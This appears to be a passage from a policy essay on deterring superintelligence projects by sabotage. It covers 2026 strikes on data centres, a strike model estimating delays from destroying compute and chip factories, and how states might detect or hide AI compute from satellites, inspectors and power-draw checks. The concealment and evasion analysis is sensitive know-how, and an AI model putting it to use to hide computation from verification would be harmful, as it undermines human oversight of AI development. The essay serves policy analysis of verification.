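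Defenders can use the same agents, and they start with some advantages. They have the source code and full access to their own systems, while an attacker may have to probe from outside. They can also search for flaws before putting software into service. CSIS similarly wants American agencies to test their plans against AI attackers. Unlike most ports or power companies, a leading AI developer may also have stronger models than its rival.

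After finding a flaw, engineers still have to write and test a repair, and they may have to interrupt important work to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that they haven't repaired yet. AI therefore probably favours defenders who can repair their systems quickly. A well-funded AI project could become harder to attack even as the companies around it become easier targets. A rival that wanted to stop the project would then have to attack it through its suppliers or consider a physical attack.

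### Physical attacks on data centres in 2026

To attack a site physically, a state must know where it is, have weapons that can reach it and be willing to risk war. Missiles and drones can destroy equipment that a cyberattack would only switch off. Two wars in 2026 provided evidence of how attacks by states affect data centres.

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February. Early the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) left open whether Iran had aimed at them. The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility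 and said they had chosen the Bahrain site because of Amazon's ties to the American military. About a week after the drone attacks, a US-Israeli missile strike hit the digital security centre of Sepah Bank in Tehran, according to the Asia Society.

AWS groups its data centres into zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE, and in April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. In mid-September, AWS still could not restore Bahrain or one of the UAE zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It had run out of ways to recover data that Bahrain customers had not moved in time, and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. Most Bahrain customers had moved elsewhere before the second failure. Although the sites were out of use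 for more than six months, many of the services they had hosted were not down for that long.

The data centres attacked in the war between Russia and Ukraine are a closer comparison with an AI project. Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres in late September 2026. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six Russian data centres of Yandex, a large internet company. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that two of the three shut down completely. The three sites reportedly house Yandex's AI supercomputers, but the company has not disclosed whether the attacks damaged the supercomputers. The sites have a combined power capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly an eighth that of Colossus 2.

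Ukraine hit five Russian data centres in under two weeks, according to *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*, a report in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. Yandex told customers it had restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other sites, but experts thought rebuilding could take months or years. Another target was a data centre under construction for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which said the attack had not affected its services.

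Recovery depends partly on whether the victim can buy new equipment. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, writes that Yandex's supercomputers use American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia can't easily replace. Oleg Shakirov, a researcher quoted in Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, says Russia must also import most of the other equipment, despite sanctions and high demand worldwide. A Chinese project that relied on smuggled chips would have the same problem. An American project could order replacements openly, although it might have to wait for them. The same damage could therefore delay a Chinese project longer than an American one, which would make sabotage more effective for the United States than for China.

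Neither war tested an attack on a frontier AI project. Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders. The attackers had other aims, and they were already at war. Moving the work elsewhere would be harder for a frontier developer than it was for cloud customers. A typical customer needs a small part of a data centre, and another site can usually provide it. A large training run may need most of the developer's best site, so there may be nowhere else with enough free chips. However, a strike destroys computing capacity, not knowledge, so a developer that keeps copies of its model elsewhere can continue more slowly with its remaining chips.

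The strikes in the Gulf did little to discourage new construction. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on over $100 billion of AI building projects there had generally continued more than seven months later, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Commercial owners evidently thought the expected return still justified the risk. A government that believed it was building a decisive advantage would presumably accept more risk.

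### Wider hostilities

When a state can't stop a project directly, it can threaten something else its rival values. Hendrycks and colleagues' examples include attacks on many data centres at once and threats against assets unrelated to AI. Such threats require broad military or economic power, and they must be made openly so that the rival knows what it stands to lose and why. They work for as long as the rival believes them.

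Iran has threatened countries and investors that support American technology companies. In October 2026, the speaker of its parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority", EnterpriseAM reports. He warned governments, funds and firms in the region not to provide money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran accuses of helping its enemies. Such threats can affect a project that is too well protected to attack. But they also widen the dispute beyond AI, and carrying them out could lead to a general war.

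### What it costs to protect a project

Hendrycks and colleagues think defence against sabotage is infeasible. They argue that no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, so a state would have to build deep underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputers underground would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be even harder. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during the long construction or threaten other assets.

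These objections are not equally strong. Insiders and hackers threaten every data centre, so burying one isn't enough to protect it, though it could still help. The threat to other assets matters most if the site itself might survive. A great power might spend even several hundred billion dollars if it expected a decisive advantage in return.

Delay may be the larger drawback. If the record for computing capacity at a single site kept doubling every seven months, rival sites would become about 35 times as powerful during a three-year delay, though that trend may well slow. A state could reduce the setback by digging first and buying the newest chips at the end, but it would have to guess years in advance how much power and cooling they would need. A state in no hurry might accept the delay, but it would be very hard to accept in a close race.

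Protection against weaker attacks is cheaper. Walls and protection for servers could add about 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre, according to a security company quoted in The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The company sells blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making the measures look affordable, but its estimate still suggests that many owners could get some protection against drones for little extra money. A security consultant quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* said that missile attacks had not been the industry's top priority, and few companies were building underground.

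The UAE has started to reconsider its plan for a single 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* describes a new plan that would probably spread the data centres across the country. Officials are also considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first gigawatt costs $30 billion, so all five would cost about $150 billion at the same rate. An extra 5 to 7% would be $7.5 billion to $10.5 billion, far less than the estimate for burying a frontier project. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the real cost or timetable, and the company leading the project says work is progressing as planned.

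Spreading a project's chips across several sites forces an attacker to hit more targets. A single successful attack could stop a project with all its chips at one site, but if the chips are spread evenly over ten sites, the attacker has to destroy six to remove more than half. Smaller sites are also easier to hide. However, the defender has to pay for extra buildings and power connections, and training across distant sites needs very fast links and may still be less efficient.

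MAIM's proponents advise against hardening data centres, but the UAE has reason to do it because Iranian drones have already hit some on its territory. American and Chinese companies could soon have the same reason, and a rival watching the construction would find it hard to tell whether they were protecting a commercial service or preparing to build superintelligence.

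## How long military strikes would delay a project

In the earlier example, a campaign of sabotage had to delay its target by more than 2.5 years to be worth its cost, and by more than 7.5 years if each year of the campaign cost twice as much. No state has attacked a frontier AI project, so there is no record of how long one would take to recover. The most detailed estimate comes from a 2026 strike model, which simulates how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence after losing some of its compute. The model's code is public, so anyone can rerun the scenarios with different inputs. Adam Khoja, who defends MAIM, and Oscar Delaney, who has criticised it, gave the model's author feedback.

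The model starts with what an attack would have to destroy, because a government will find it much easier to approve a few drones against one building than a bombing campaign against dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country. Most critics of MAIM instead ask whether a government would dare to attack.

### How the strike model works

The calculation starts with a target in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to match an older system, each chip counts as two. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, raised effective compute more than sevenfold in 2017. The strike model uses two targets from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are the levels of effective compute at which AI becomes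 a superhuman AI researcher and at which it reaches superintelligence.

The author next forecasts how much compute each country will have. The growth of the world total comes from a projection by the forecaster Romeo Dean. Epoch AI's data on chip clusters help to divide that total between countries and show how many sites hold each country's chips. China's clusters are poorly documented, so the author uses separate estimates of chip supply and demand, which put its share at about 14%. The author lowers this to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming that the United States will have partly closed off China's access to legal imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity.

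A model of software progress, also from the AI Futures Project, then estimates the algorithmic progress that compute produces. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and increasingly to run the AI systems that design and carry out those experiments. A country that loses chips therefore also loses some future algorithmic progress.

Finally, the simulation removes compute from the forecast and runs again. The delay is the difference between the dates on which the country reaches the target with and without the attack. If the date moves from month 40 to month 52, the delay is a year. The runs differ in the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip production, whether the strikes continue, and whether the defender gathers its remaining chips into one project.

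### Why an attack on data centres wears off

The mildest scenarios include a single attack that destroys 50 to 90% of a country's present compute. Even a 90% loss delays superintelligence very little. On current trends, each year adds more new compute than the last, because factories make more chips and each chip does more work. Most of the compute that a project will eventually use has not been built yet, so the attack can't destroy it.

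As an illustration with round numbers not taken from the model, suppose a country has 1 unit of compute, its stock doubles every year, and superintelligence takes 8 units. Without an attack, the country would get there in three years. If an attack today destroys 0.9 units but the next 7 units still arrive on schedule, the country has 7.1 units after three years and reaches 8 about two months late.

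The two-month delay assumes that chips keep arriving as planned, whatever the country has lost. If its compute could grow only in proportion to what survived, losing 90% would delay the project by 3.3 years, however far away the target was.

A rule of thumb from outside the model supports the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years of progress. By this rule, a country that lost 90% of its compute, leaving it with a tenth, would at first fall one to two years behind. The gap would then shrink as the country added new chips. The rule describes competition between two undamaged countries, so it is only a rough check.

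### Attacks on chip production

An attacker can reduce future compute by destroying the factories that make it. Fewer than a dozen plants in the world make the most advanced chips or do the packaging that joins processors to fast memory. The model's author thinks that destroying them would probably prevent more than 90% of future compute for years, even if the attacker spared the suppliers of machines and memory. The longest delay from this strategy is nearly ten times the longest from attacking data centres alone.

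Attacking chip factories becomes less useful as the project advances. Early on, most of the chips the project needs have not been made yet. By the time it is close to superintelligence, most of them are installed, so destroying factories prevents only the last few deliveries, and the attacker has to go back to striking data centres.

Extending the earlier example shows both patterns. Suppose an attack on factories cuts all later deliveries to a tenth of the planned amount and production never recovers, while an attack on data centres destroys 90% of the chips in use. The table gives the delay in years.

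| Compute installed at the time of the attack | Time left before the target | Data centres only | Chip production only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3 years | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 units | 1 year | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 7.5 units | about a month | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

Attacking both chip factories and installed chips causes a delay only a little longer than the longest delay from attacking factories alone, but the delay no longer shrinks as the project nears its goal. Destroying installed chips makes the country depend on new ones again, so losing the factories matters even late in the project. The strike model's medium scenario, which combines the two attacks, shows a similar pattern.

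The table leaves out better algorithms, which shorten all these delays. If new methods also doubled effective compute every year, regardless of what happened to the chips, the 3.3 years in the last column would fall to about 1.7. Rebuilding factories would shorten the delay further.

### Sustained strikes

In the most severe scenario, the attacker destroys chip factories and 90% of existing compute, then keeps striking data centres, destroying 90% of new compute each month. If the loss of the factories cuts chip production by 90%, only 1% of the planned new compute survives.

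This causes much longer delays than the other scenarios. Adding chips to a research project brings diminishing returns, so each chip removed does more harm the fewer are left. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute. Cutting compute to 10% of its original level would then slow research to about 32% of its original speed, and cutting compute to 1% would slow research to 10%.

To gain the extra delay, the attacker would have to find almost every new site within weeks of its opening and keep bombing a great power for years. The model's author notes that such a campaign would also make peace much harder to negotiate.

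### What the defender can do with its remaining chips

After an attack, the defender's government could take control of the country's surviving AI chips and give them to the leading developer. In normal times, those chips serve many companies and millions of customers, and only some of them run the most advanced research. The strike model assumes that the government gives the developer 90% of surviving compute and 90% of whatever the country builds later, and that the developer uses all of it for research.

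Suppose the leading developer starts with 20% of national compute. In the model, a leading developer normally spends 37% of its compute on serving customers, which leaves 12.6% of the national total for research. Now an attack destroys 80% of all compute in the country. The government gives the developer nine-tenths of what is left, and the developer stops serving customers. It then has 18% of the old national total for research, which is more than it had before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy over 86% of the country's compute to leave the project with less than it started with. (The 20% is an assumption for this example.)

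In the simulation, this response almost cancels the delay from the combined attack on data centres and factories if the government responds in the same month. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading project can end up better off than if there had been no attack. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could alarm the American government into giving its best developer more compute than it would otherwise have had. The author thinks a government would very likely respond this way, because the fear that leads one state to attack would also lead the other to take control of its own chips.

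A month would be very little time to redirect the surviving chips to a single project. The chips would be of different types and scattered over many sites, so the project could not use them as efficiently as one large cluster. Hospitals, banks and armed forces would object to losing services they rely on. Gathering the chips into fewer sites would also give the attacker better targets for a second strike.

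The defender also gains less if its compute was already concentrated before the attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to centralise its compute anyway, in clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese developer can come close to American ones. If that developer already held 80% of national compute and still spent 37% of it on customers, the same attack would cut its research compute from about 50% of the old national total to 18%, even after the government took over the rest. The United States has more to gain from concentration because rival companies own its chips. An American attack on a centralised Chinese project could therefore cause a longer delay than a Chinese attack that destroyed the same share of American compute.

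### How much time an attack buys

The model's author suggests treating an attack on compute as a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, it delays the project by at most three years in any scenario. By then the project has most of the algorithms it needs, and its methods are improving quickly enough to make up for many of the missing chips. The defender eventually reaches superintelligence if it is determined enough to continue.

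A three-year delay would be just long enough to justify the campaign in the earlier example at the lower yearly cost, but far too short at the higher one. The strike model therefore gives only weak support to deterrence by denial, because a stopped project could resume within a few years.

The attacker would also need to hit several dozen targets to delay a project by several years. The author considers this estimate conservative, and each target might contain several buildings that the attacker would have to destroy separately. A smaller attack would be easier to present as a limited act and combine with an offer to negotiate, but it would cause little delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which could easily escalate. The number of targets in the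 strike model makes this worry more serious, because nobody would mistake strikes on dozens of sites for a warning.

### The best time to strike has the weakest evidence

An early attack has to hit fewer targets and does the most damage to the supply of chips. But a government that struck early would have to believe, years before any system could demonstrate it, that superintelligence was possible, that its rival was going to build it, and that the danger justified a war. If the government waited until a rival's model showed alarming abilities in weapons research or hacking, the chips that trained the model would already be running, and an attack on the factories would come too late to have much effect.

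Under the rule for striking at suspected projects, and with the values assumed earlier, a saboteur that expects a strike to cause a five-year delay has to be at least 70% sure that the project is real. If waiting reduces the delay to three years, the saboteur has to be 90% sure. Waiting improves the evidence but also raises how sure the saboteur has to be. A cautious government could decide at first that the evidence is too weak to justify an attack, and later that the delay would be too short to make one worthwhile.

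This problem is less severe for attacks on data centres alone, which are more useful when the target is close, as the table shows. But these attacks cause the shortest delays overall.

### Why China would find it harder to strike

The United States is better able than China to carry out such an attack. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) stressed that the United States owns far more AI chips, and more advanced ones. Destroying 90% of American compute would therefore require hitting many more sites than destroying the same share of China's. Those sites are also an ocean away from China. According to the strike analysis, China's armed forces are much less able to fight at that distance, and a Chinese first strike would be almost infeasible, while an American one would be very difficult.

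If China destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, it would also damage its own AI industry. The factories mainly supply American companies, but Chinese developers depend on the same chips, which they import, smuggle or rent abroad. If the United States retaliated by striking Chinese data centres, China would probably end up further behind than before.

An American attack on China would face fewer targets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* explains that limited access to chips makes large AI supercomputers more expensive to build in China and reduces the number of projects there. The same shortage would slow China's recovery. The United States can also limit Chinese compute without an attack by tightening export controls.

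China's nearest equivalent is its control of rare earths and other processed minerals. The strike model's author doubts that it would be as effective, since the United States could buy from Australia and Canada or relax its own environmental rules and mine more at home. But *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, notes that production of critical raw materials is concentrated in a few unstable or authoritarian countries, and that small shortages of copper or transformer steel can delay a data centre by years. The United States would need these materials quickly after an attack, so a Chinese export ban could do more harm then than in peacetime, although new suppliers might eventually replace what China withheld.

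The imbalance makes MAIM look less mutual. It resembles the earlier case in which A could stop B with little loss to itself but B could not stop A, except that here either side would suffer significant losses by attacking. If China could not credibly threaten American data centres, it would have to rely on espionage and cyberattack, or threaten something other than AI. The model's author suggests that a third nuclear power with no AI infrastructure of its own might threaten both countries' projects to gain time to negotiate, since it would have nothing comparable to lose in return.

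### What happens if the defender stops building

The delays are short only if the defender spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule. The author accepts that real attacks would frighten private investors and insurers, but suggests that the defender's government might fund the sites itself if it thought they were important enough for a rival to bomb.

An attack would cause a much longer delay if it also slowed construction. In the first example, losing 90% of existing compute delayed the target by two months. If the attack also halved every later delivery, the delay would be about 13 months. Even a determined government would struggle to build at the planned rate, because an attack destroys power connections and cooling as well as chips. New chips could sit unused until a site with power and cooling was ready for them.

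The evidence on how strikes affect investment is mixed. Work on most AI building projects in the Gulf continued after the Iranian strikes, but those strikes hit a few commercial sites rather than most of a country's compute. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay in opening would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. An owner could survive one such loss, but private companies would probably stop building if they expected to lose whole data centres repeatedly, unless the government insured them. The model assumes full-speed construction, so its delays are too short, perhaps by a year or more if public money arrives slowly.

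### China's share of compute

The fall in China's share from 14% to 9% is a smaller concern for the length of the delay, because the model uses the lower figure both with and without an attack, so much of its effect cancels out. The fall matters more for the comparison between the two countries. If export controls leak and China keeps its 14%, it would have about 56% more compute than the model assumes. That would make it a stronger competitor with more sites to attack, and would reduce the American advantage in striking.

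Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China, which is close to the lower number, and Astral Codex Ten gives the United States about ten times as much as China. These independent estimates don't show which share is right, because they count different things and smuggled chips are hard to count. Smuggled chips would also be hard for an attacker to find, so China could recover faster if more of its compute were smuggled than if the same amount were in known data centres.

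### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The software model includes a feedback loop like the intelligence recursion that MAIM's proponents expect. This loop is a large part of why even severe strikes can't delay superintelligence indefinitely. Once AI systems do most of the research, a project can progress rapidly with the chips it has left. If the loop is weaker than the model assumes, progress will depend on physical compute for longer, and the same attack will cause a longer delay.

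The feedback loop is also much of the reason to attack, because it could turn a short lead into a decisive advantage. The case for striking is therefore most urgent if the loop exists, which is also when strikes would be least effective. MAIM's proponents could reply that a delay of one or two years is more valuable when events move fast, but they would then have to explain what states would do with that time.

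*Against racing to AGI* extends the point about software, arguing that better algorithms, hardware and methods of training across many sites will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for moving beyond the current frontier. Developers could then keep advancing even if every strike on a large site succeeded. The strike model already accounts for some of these gains through effective compute, but it also assumes that most chips will remain in large clusters. If attacks or the fear of them lead developers to spread their computing across more sites, as the UAE is now considering, striking several dozen targets will not be enough.

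### A wider war could cause a longer delay

The strike model includes only the loss of compute and chip production. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes MAIM as also including attacks on the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. Such attacks could matter a lot in the United States, which, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, already struggles to add power fast enough for its new data centres. Damage to a power station might delay new sites as well as existing ones.

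*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a far more pessimistic account of war's effects. Besides destroying data centres and power plants, war could wreck factories that depend on specialised parts from a single place. It could also reduce demand for chips, so that nobody invested in making them, and divert computing capacity to the armed forces. Even a quick and bloodless Chinese invasion of Taiwan could halt production. The paper quotes Mark Liu, then chair of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as saying that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable. On this view, a war could delay transformative AI to 2043 or beyond, many years longer than any delay in the strike model's main estimate.

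Part of the disagreement is about where the surviving chips would go. In the strike model they go to the leading AI project, and in the 2023 forecast they go to the war effort. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the war would probably choose the AI project. One that was running out of missiles and struggling to keep its power grid working might not be able to wait for superintelligence. The forecast came from sceptics of rapid progress, and its date is a poor guide now, but its account of what war disrupts doesn't depend on that date. A long war between the United States and China could easily delay a project by more than five years, though the attacker would suffer much of the same damage.

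The model's estimates also take the share of compute destroyed as given and don't account for the difficulty of finding it. If an attacker knows where 80% of a country's chips are and destroys 90% of those, it removes 72% of the total. The remaining 28% is almost three times what would be left after a 90% loss. If the government then gives most of those chips to one project, that project may have more compute for research than it had before the attack.

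## Hidden sites and the chance of finding them

A state that feared an attack would try to hide some of its chips, and its rival would have to find them before destroying them. In the earlier model of cheating, lowering the chance of detection, *d*, from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to make a hidden project worth starting.

### What a large AI project gives away

A frontier AI project uses a lot of electricity day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the demand of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a site of this size needs cooling towers or large chillers. Construction is visible earlier, since workers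 clear the ground, run new power lines and bring in heavy equipment for months before the first chip is switched on.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out how these signals fade as a site shrinks. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
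|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. The site fits into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The smallest site fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external features.

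Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found every one above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better with methods they don't publish.

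Satellites also do not require the rival's permission. Aircraft give a closer view but need access to the rival's airspace, and getting electricity records requires the cooperation of its power companies. Those records would also not show a site that generated its own power.

Better chips will weaken the power and cooling signals even of large projects. Scher and Thiergart report that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s would need about 32 megawatts with chips made three years later. With chips made five years later, it would need 12 megawatts, which is close to the limit of what satellites can detect. But a project would have to grow to stay at the frontier, because the computing used to train frontier AI has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI*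 (2025).

### Chips, people and networks

Chip purchases leave a trail whatever the building looks like. The few companies that make advanced AI chips keep customer records, and investigators can also follow the chips after the first sale. C4ADS (2026), an American research non-profit, used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to study how restricted chips reach China. TechRepublic's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* describes reports that American authorities hid tracking devices in some shipments.

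It is easier to find out who bought AI chips than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers about 15% of the chips, but Epoch AI looks only for large sites that analysts can confirm from public sources.

A hidden project also needs researchers, engineers, electricians and guards. Rivals may notice when well-known researchers change jobs or stop publishing, and any member of staff could talk. If each has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 39% with 500 staff and about 5% with 50. A government would presumably choose people it trusted, which would lower both figures.

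Splitting a project across many sites can make it easier to detect through network traffic, because chips that would exchange most of their data inside one building have to exchange it over long-distance links. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several detection methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That conclusion assumes that governments have already agreed to a pause and monitor chips. Without such an agreement, a rival state would have fewer ways to detect the operation.

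### Secret work inside a declared data centre

A state could also run a secret project in a data centre it has declared for another purpose. The declared purpose would explain the electricity, cooling and staff.

Power meters inside the data centre give inspectors a limited check on secret computation. An inspector can estimate how much power the declared work should use and check whether the chips use more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much secret computation could fit within the uncertainty of such an estimate. In its headline case, secret work could run at 1.16 times the maximum rate of the declared work, so the readings rule out very little. The figure can exceed 1 because secret work in a less precise number format could run twice as fast. If the inspector can assume that the secret work uses the formats usual in training frontier models, the figure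 falls to 0.66. Rerunning the declared work to check it reduces the figure to about 0.34, and the strictest set of checks reduces it to about 0.07, which at a site with 100,000 chips is still the work of 7,000 chips.

### Whether the visible signs show the danger

Even a state that found every data centre might misjudge how close its rival was to superintelligence. AI Frontiers bases its observability argument partly on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. DeepSeek used much less infrastructure than its American competitors and credited better algorithms for part of its success, so a count of its chips would have given little warning. A state could also overestimate its rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake them for part of a bid for superintelligence.

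The essay adds that progress could be too fast for intelligence services to follow, and that they would have many places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, and some work at several sites.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that intelligence services watch people and models as well as buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues list the professional activities of AI scientists among the things to observe. A source inside a laboratory could report a new algorithm that no satellite would show. Many leading Chinese developers also release models that anyone can download and test. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that human sources will become more important because AI will fill other channels with disinformation and noise. But it also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where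 foreign officers will operate.

The reply answers the objection about algorithms, but it makes deterrence depend on sources that a rival can remove. A government can arrest a spy, though it can't stop satellites from passing overhead. Released models are also an incomplete guide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that tests of public products miss systems that a developer uses only in private, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the results. DeepSeek took Washington by surprise even though it published its work, and a secret state project would be much harder to follow.

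AI Frontiers also argues that China has the easier task, because American laboratories have weak security and Chinese ones are hard to infiltrate. If so, the United States is better able to strike but less able to identify targets.

Spying on a laboratory also risks theft, since a spy who can report on a new algorithm can usually steal it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that threats of sabotage keep the peace only while states can see a lot of each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to observe the projects and, if necessary, interfere. They think visibility is probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

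### How an agreement could improve detection

States could learn more about each other by agreeing to be checked. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work describes three goals for verification: tracking where AI chips are, confirming that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of what models can do.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts on how to check AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. In their framework, each state declares its large clusters of chips and what it does with them. The other side then has to confirm that the state has described the work accurately, that the work follows the rules, that the declared data centres do no other large-scale work, and that the state has no hidden data centres.

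One proposal has six largely independent layers of evidence. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images only supplement these layers. States could set up the last three layers with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical layers could give stronger evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve several problems.

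A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 40% of hidden sites, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 40%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as dangerous AI needs less compute, because the other checks apply to chips that inspectors already know about. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

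That search would have to find very small sites under some proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, is the strictest of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. It would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably find. Inspectors would have to rely on chip records and human sources to find clusters that small.

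*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that remote monitoring can detect large AI facilities but is of limited use against a state trying to hide them. On-site inspections give more assurance but need the state's consent. Some of the equipment needed for verification also doesn't exist yet. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a workable scheme that would require new monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing secrets.

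The cost looks modest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, report an estimate of less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Secrecy may be the greater obstacle. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that each improvement in assurance may expose something valuable to the other side, while limiting that exposure leaves doubt about whether the state is cheating.

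### How much compute a state could hide

Nobody has measured how much AI compute is hidden, but several estimates indicate the scale. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the latter, leaving around a million chips, or 5% of the world total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

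A million H100s would need about 1,300 megawatts, more than the largest site that Epoch AI expects to be operating in November 2026. A state could hardly hide a site that large. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They stress that the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain.

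Smuggling shows how many chips can escape existing controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is more than twice that, which would mean that most of the smuggled chips left no public evidence. Many of these chips probably do ordinary commercial work, but a government could use them for a hidden project without appearing in the manufacturers' records.

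The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China, assumes that both governments would use chip companies' customer records to locate existing chips and would send inspectors to chip factories and data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million. If China held 10% of the world's AI compute and all the missing chips were Chinese, it would have hidden about 15% of its own supply.

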